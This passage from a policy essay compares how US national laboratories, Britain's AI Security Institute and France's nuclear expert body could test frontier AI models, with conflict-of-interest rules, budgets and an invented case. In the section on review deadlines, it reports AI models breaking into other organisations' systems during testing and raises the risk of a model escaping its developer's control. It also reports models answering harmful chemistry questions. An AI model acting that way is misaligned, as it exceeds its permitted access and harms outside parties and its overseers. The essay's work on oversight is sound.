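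#### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkspur has built a frontier model. CAISI offers Oak Ridge $2 million to find out how well the model can plan cyberattacks and whether it gives useful advice on enriching uranium for a weapon.

Larkspur, a Genesis partner, supplies its model to Oak Ridge's scientists, and the Energy Department pays the laboratory $30 million a year for research that relies on the model. Larkspur also rents land from the Department for a data centre near the laboratory. Section 170A binds only the NRC, but suppose Congress has applied the same rule to CAISI.

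Oak Ridge would first have to disclose its relevant work and relationships, including the research that uses Larkspur's model, anything that the laboratory's operator, UT-Battelle, does for the company, the Department's partnership, and the lease. When the NRC's staff studied the laboratories' conflicts in 1998, they counted the owner's interests because the owner approves all work that a laboratory does for others.

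CAISI would then ask whether a *conflict is unlikely*. It would only have to judge whether Oak Ridge's position might bias the result, not whether anyone is dishonest. Oak Ridge has $30 million of work that depends on Larkspur, 15 times the value of the test. Its scientists would also lose a tool they use every day if the findings led Larkspur to withdraw the model. The bias could be hard to spot. A tester could spend two days trying to get the model to break into a network and accurately report failure, even though another tester might have succeeded on the fifth day. A conflict seems likely enough that CAISI could not rule it out.

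Conditions in the contract could address only part of the conflict. CAISI could fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, have its own staff repeat a sample of the tests, and require Oak Ridge to publish its findings. It could also keep scientists who use the model in their research off the project, though under the NRC's rules that would not be enough, because the NRC judges a contractor as a whole. No condition in CAISI's contract could take away the Department's right to approve the work. The Department is only Larkspur's partner, so this is less serious than an applicant approving its own reviewer, but the Department could still delay the order or discourage the laboratory from taking another.

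CAISI would therefore need a *waiver*, which the NRC grants only for vital work that nobody else can do well, and only if it can neutralise the conflict by other means. The two halves of the job come out differently:

- **Uranium enrichment.** Very few people outside the Department's laboratories and contractors could judge the advice, and the work is clearly vital. CAISI could justify a waiver, with its own technical review as a safeguard.
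- **Cyberattacks.** CAISI's staff, private firms or a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department could run these tests. CAISI should refuse the waiver and go to one of them.

Sending the cyber tests to Sandia would not solve the problem, since the Energy Department owns Sandia too. If Congress copied section 170A as it stands today, CAISI could avoid the whole analysis, even for the cyber tests, because an exception Congress added in 2005 would require it only to find "adequate justification" for hiring the laboratory.

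Real partnerships may involve less money or give laboratories more freedom than Larkspur's does. But every developer that CAISI tests is a partner, so a strict rule would make waivers routine at the laboratories. The NRC's staff warned in 1998 that routine waivers would damage the rule's credibility.

#### The buyer's stake

CAISI might also have trouble staying neutral. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. A laboratory's independence from developers would be of little use if the agency that hired it could suppress the results.

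### Results in time to matter

The NRC has taken years to turn laboratory findings into rules, and some AI models are out of date within months. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's o1 model solved 2% of a set of very hard mathematics problems and its next model, o3, solved 25% months later.

Testers have shown that they can work much faster than the NRC. The UK institute may have started testing Mythos before the announcement, so the six-day figure could be too low, but its findings still appeared while people were deciding what to do about the model. Testing tools also outlast the models, as the NRC's safety codes outlasted the reactor designs they were first written for. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*,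 Scale had already run it on about 30 models. The best got about 67% of the answers right. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway, a problem developers could address in their next versions.

Such a test becomes less useful if developers can train on its questions, so Scale has kept the data private. The NRC has not had this problem with steel, because publishing a test doesn't change how steel performs. A laboratory testing AI would also have to keep its questions private, and write new ones as old ones leaked.

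A more serious objection is that release is the wrong deadline for a review. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a dangerous model could do harm while its developer was training it or using it only in-house. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or it could escape its developer's control. Several incidents in 2026 support her argument. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Claude breached other organisations, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These incidents happened during testing, so a government review in the 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent them.

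Hastings-Woodhouse recommends tying reports to the training itself. For a project run by the government, she proposes a report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows one of a list of worrying abilities, and whenever *effective compute* rises by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold.

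These factors make a large difference to how often a tester would be at work. One forecast she cites is that developers will be able to train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030, seven years after GPT-4's release. The number of tests is the number of times one must multiply by the factor to reach 10,000:

| New tests at each | Tests on the way to 10,000 times | Average gap over seven years |
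|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 13 | 6 months |
| Quadrupling | 6 | 13 months |
| Sixfold increase | 5 | 16 months |

Better algorithms would make the tests more frequent. Even so, a standing team at a laboratory could keep up if developers gave it access during training, which none of them has to do. It would fall behind if each test needed a new statement of work, a proposal, a cost negotiation and the Department's approval, as an order from the NRC does.

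Some research will be slow even with little paperwork. For example, measuring whether a model helps beginners grow bacteria requires recruiting beginners and waiting for the bacteria to grow. Such results would arrive in time to influence the next model's safeguards, but probably not the current model's release.

### Testers inside the government

Britain has avoided the problem of the laboratories' owner by employing its testers directly. Its AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a ministry, gets £66 million a year, about eight times CAISI's budget. It has more than 100 technical staff, leaders who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Besides testing models, it researches whether they behave as intended and how to control them if they don't, and it gives grants to researchers elsewhere.

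The institute's in-house testing has advantages over the NRC's arrangement. The person who asks the question and the person who runs the test work for the same organisation, so a researcher can try something new without a contract change, and no other department has to approve the work. The institute can also publish quickly, as it did with Mythos.

The institute has no right to see the models. It tests them under voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in 2026. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published in September, the institute wrote that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos 5.1 model to US organisations. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long that would last,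 he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

An American institute would not depend on a foreign government, but it would still need the developers' consent. It would also be close to politics. The UK institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, which helps its findings reach the top of government quickly but makes it harder to show that politics never affects them.

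Pressure is growing in Britain to add legal powers. The Commons committee's ten gaps include the lack of a statutory right of access to models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and of a power to stop a dangerous model. When Narayan announced new security plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Within two weeks the government had proposed a new clause for its cyber security bill. The clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

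If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have built its expertise before adding the power. The NRC got its powers and its research office on the same day, but the order may not matter much as long as the experts are still there when the power takes effect.

### A separate expert body

Until the end of 2024, France kept its nuclear safety experts separate from both the industry and the regulator. The regulator, the ASN, made the decisions. For about 300 cases a year that needed expert study, it relied on the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), a public body with its own researchers. Batinfo reported that, by the unions' count, the ASN had 500 staff and the IRSN 1,750.

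In February 2023 the institute's ethics commission argued for this separation (IRSN, 2023). Because the institute's experts do not help make the decision, it said, they can concentrate on the risk, whatever they think of nuclear power. A national laboratory working for the NRC has a similar freedom, since it may not make regulatory decisions either. But IRSN could build its own long-term research programme, while an NRC contractor mostly answers the questions the NRC pays for.

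The government had already decided to merge the two bodies. The National Assembly rejected the merger that spring, but the government reintroduced it in a bill that December, and Parliament passed it in April 2024. Sénat's *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024) gives the arguments on both sides. France was planning to extend the lives of its reactors and build at least six more, and small companies were introducing new designs. Supporters expected a single body to end delays caused by friction between the two, keep scarce specialists together and give the public one voice in an emergency.

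Opponents doubted that the reform would save time. In a motion published by IRSN (2023), the institute's research steering committee complained that the government had given no clear public justification beyond faster decisions. The unions at both organisations jointly protested that the reform was sudden, had no impact study and would disrupt staff just as the workload grew. The senators who examined the bill favoured it but worried that experts might shape their conclusions to suit a decision their own organisation wanted to make.

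Bernard Doroszczuk, then head of the ASN, disputed this. According to OPECST (2023), Parliament's office for assessing scientific choices, he replied that only the authority's board made decisions, and that the board was completely separate from the staff who did the expert work.

The senators still wanted the separation in the law. The government's draft would have separated expert study from decisions only in cases that went to the board, about 30 of the 300 a year. The Senate extended this to all cases and required different people to be responsible for the study and the decision. The final law kept the separation of staff, with some changes to its scope. It also required the new authority to publish its expert findings. It created an ethics commission, partly because the authority does research with the companies it regulates.

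The merged body, the ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. In its first annual report, ASNR (2026) described its in-house expertise as the basis of its technical independence. But two months later, ASNR's *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026) warned that much of the government's cut of about €30 million to the agency's €135 million operating budget would come from its core work, especially research. It also asked for the return of six researchers' posts lost in the merger.

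The government might have cut IRSN's budget just as deeply if it had stayed separate, so the merger may not have caused the cuts. But research now shares a budget with inspections and licensing, which usually have more pressing deadlines. The NRC's Office of Research is in the same position, and the NRC's 2027 budget request also cuts research more than licensing. An AI testing body inside a regulator would probably face the same pressure whenever a developer was waiting for an answer.

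France's example also shows that a separate body needs political support to survive. The IRSN was large and respected, and the government abolished it mainly to get faster decisions. Developers who release new models every few months would have an even stronger argument that a separate expert body slows them down.

### What an AI version would need

The comparisons suggest that no single design solves every problem. The laboratories have unique knowledge but an owner with a stake in the outcome, the UK institute has good staff but no right of access, and the IRSN was independent but could not prevent its own dissolution. An American version could combine a testing agency with its own experts and laboratory contracts for the work that only laboratories can do.

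**In law:**

- A right of access to frontier models during training and in-house use as well as before release, including versions with weaker safeguards.
- A right to order work from the laboratories, like the one section 205 gives the NRC, but with a rule for what happens when the Energy Department wants the same computers or people.
- Published limits, and a body with the power to require a fix or a delay when a model exceeds them. Developers would need a quick way to appeal.
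- A conflict-of-interest rule under which the agency could hire a conflicted laboratory only for work that nobody else can do.
- A duty to publish findings. For secret ones, cleared experts from outside the agency should be able to check the method.
- Separate people for the expert assessment and the decision, as in France, and protection for laboratory staff who report bad news. Curtis Haire's experience at Idaho shows why they would need it.

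**In money**, the figures for the NRC and for AI testing give a rough minimum:

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 technical staff | The NRC's average of $235,000 per post | $24 million |
| Computing for 12 models | 512 chips for 30 days each, at $3 an hour | $13 million |
| Laboratory contracts | About what the NRC would have for research contracts in 2027 | $22 million |
| Total | | $59 million |

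This is about six times CAISI's budget, though still less than the UK institute's. The figure is probably too low, because AI specialists cost more than the NRC's average employee and it leaves out secure buildings. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an enlarged CAISI would need at least $67 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set it up. Fees on developers could cover some of the cost, as licensees' fees cover most of the NRC's costs. Developers would then have a reason to lobby for less research, as reactor owners do.

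The agency would need staff who could design a test and recognise a bad one. A new agency that hired mainly contract managers would quickly repeat the NRC's mistake of the 1980s. The agency would also need stable leadership. CAISI lost one director within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. The laboratory teams would need multi-year funding, because specialists will leave if they have no work between orders.

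### What could start without a regulator

Much of the preparation needs no new law, because the laboratories already work for other agencies and developers already cooperate on some tests.

The Energy Department's weapons scientists could extend their nuclear tests from Claude to other companies' models, if the companies agreed. Sandia could publish methods for testing AI in simulated power systems, where utilities are the likely users and the AI need not be a closed frontier model. CAISI could commission private question sets in biology and cybersecurity like the one Scale built for chemistry.

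Laboratories could also work on models with public weights without asking anyone for access. They could check whether a developer's published safety method works when someone else applies it, or how much a larger testing budget changes a result. They could also develop ways to examine every step an agent takes, which Kapoor identified as a gap. Results from these models would not transfer perfectly to the most capable closed models, just as results from small steel samples do not transfer perfectly to a reactor vessel. But if Congress later gave an agency the right to test the closed models, the laboratories would already have the methods and trained staff.

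CAISI could adopt the disclosure step of section 170A now, by asking each laboratory to list its ties to the developer before a test and publishing the list with the result. This would show how often conflicts of interest arose, though it would not remove them. Congress would need to know that frequency before deciding whether the laboratories should do this work.
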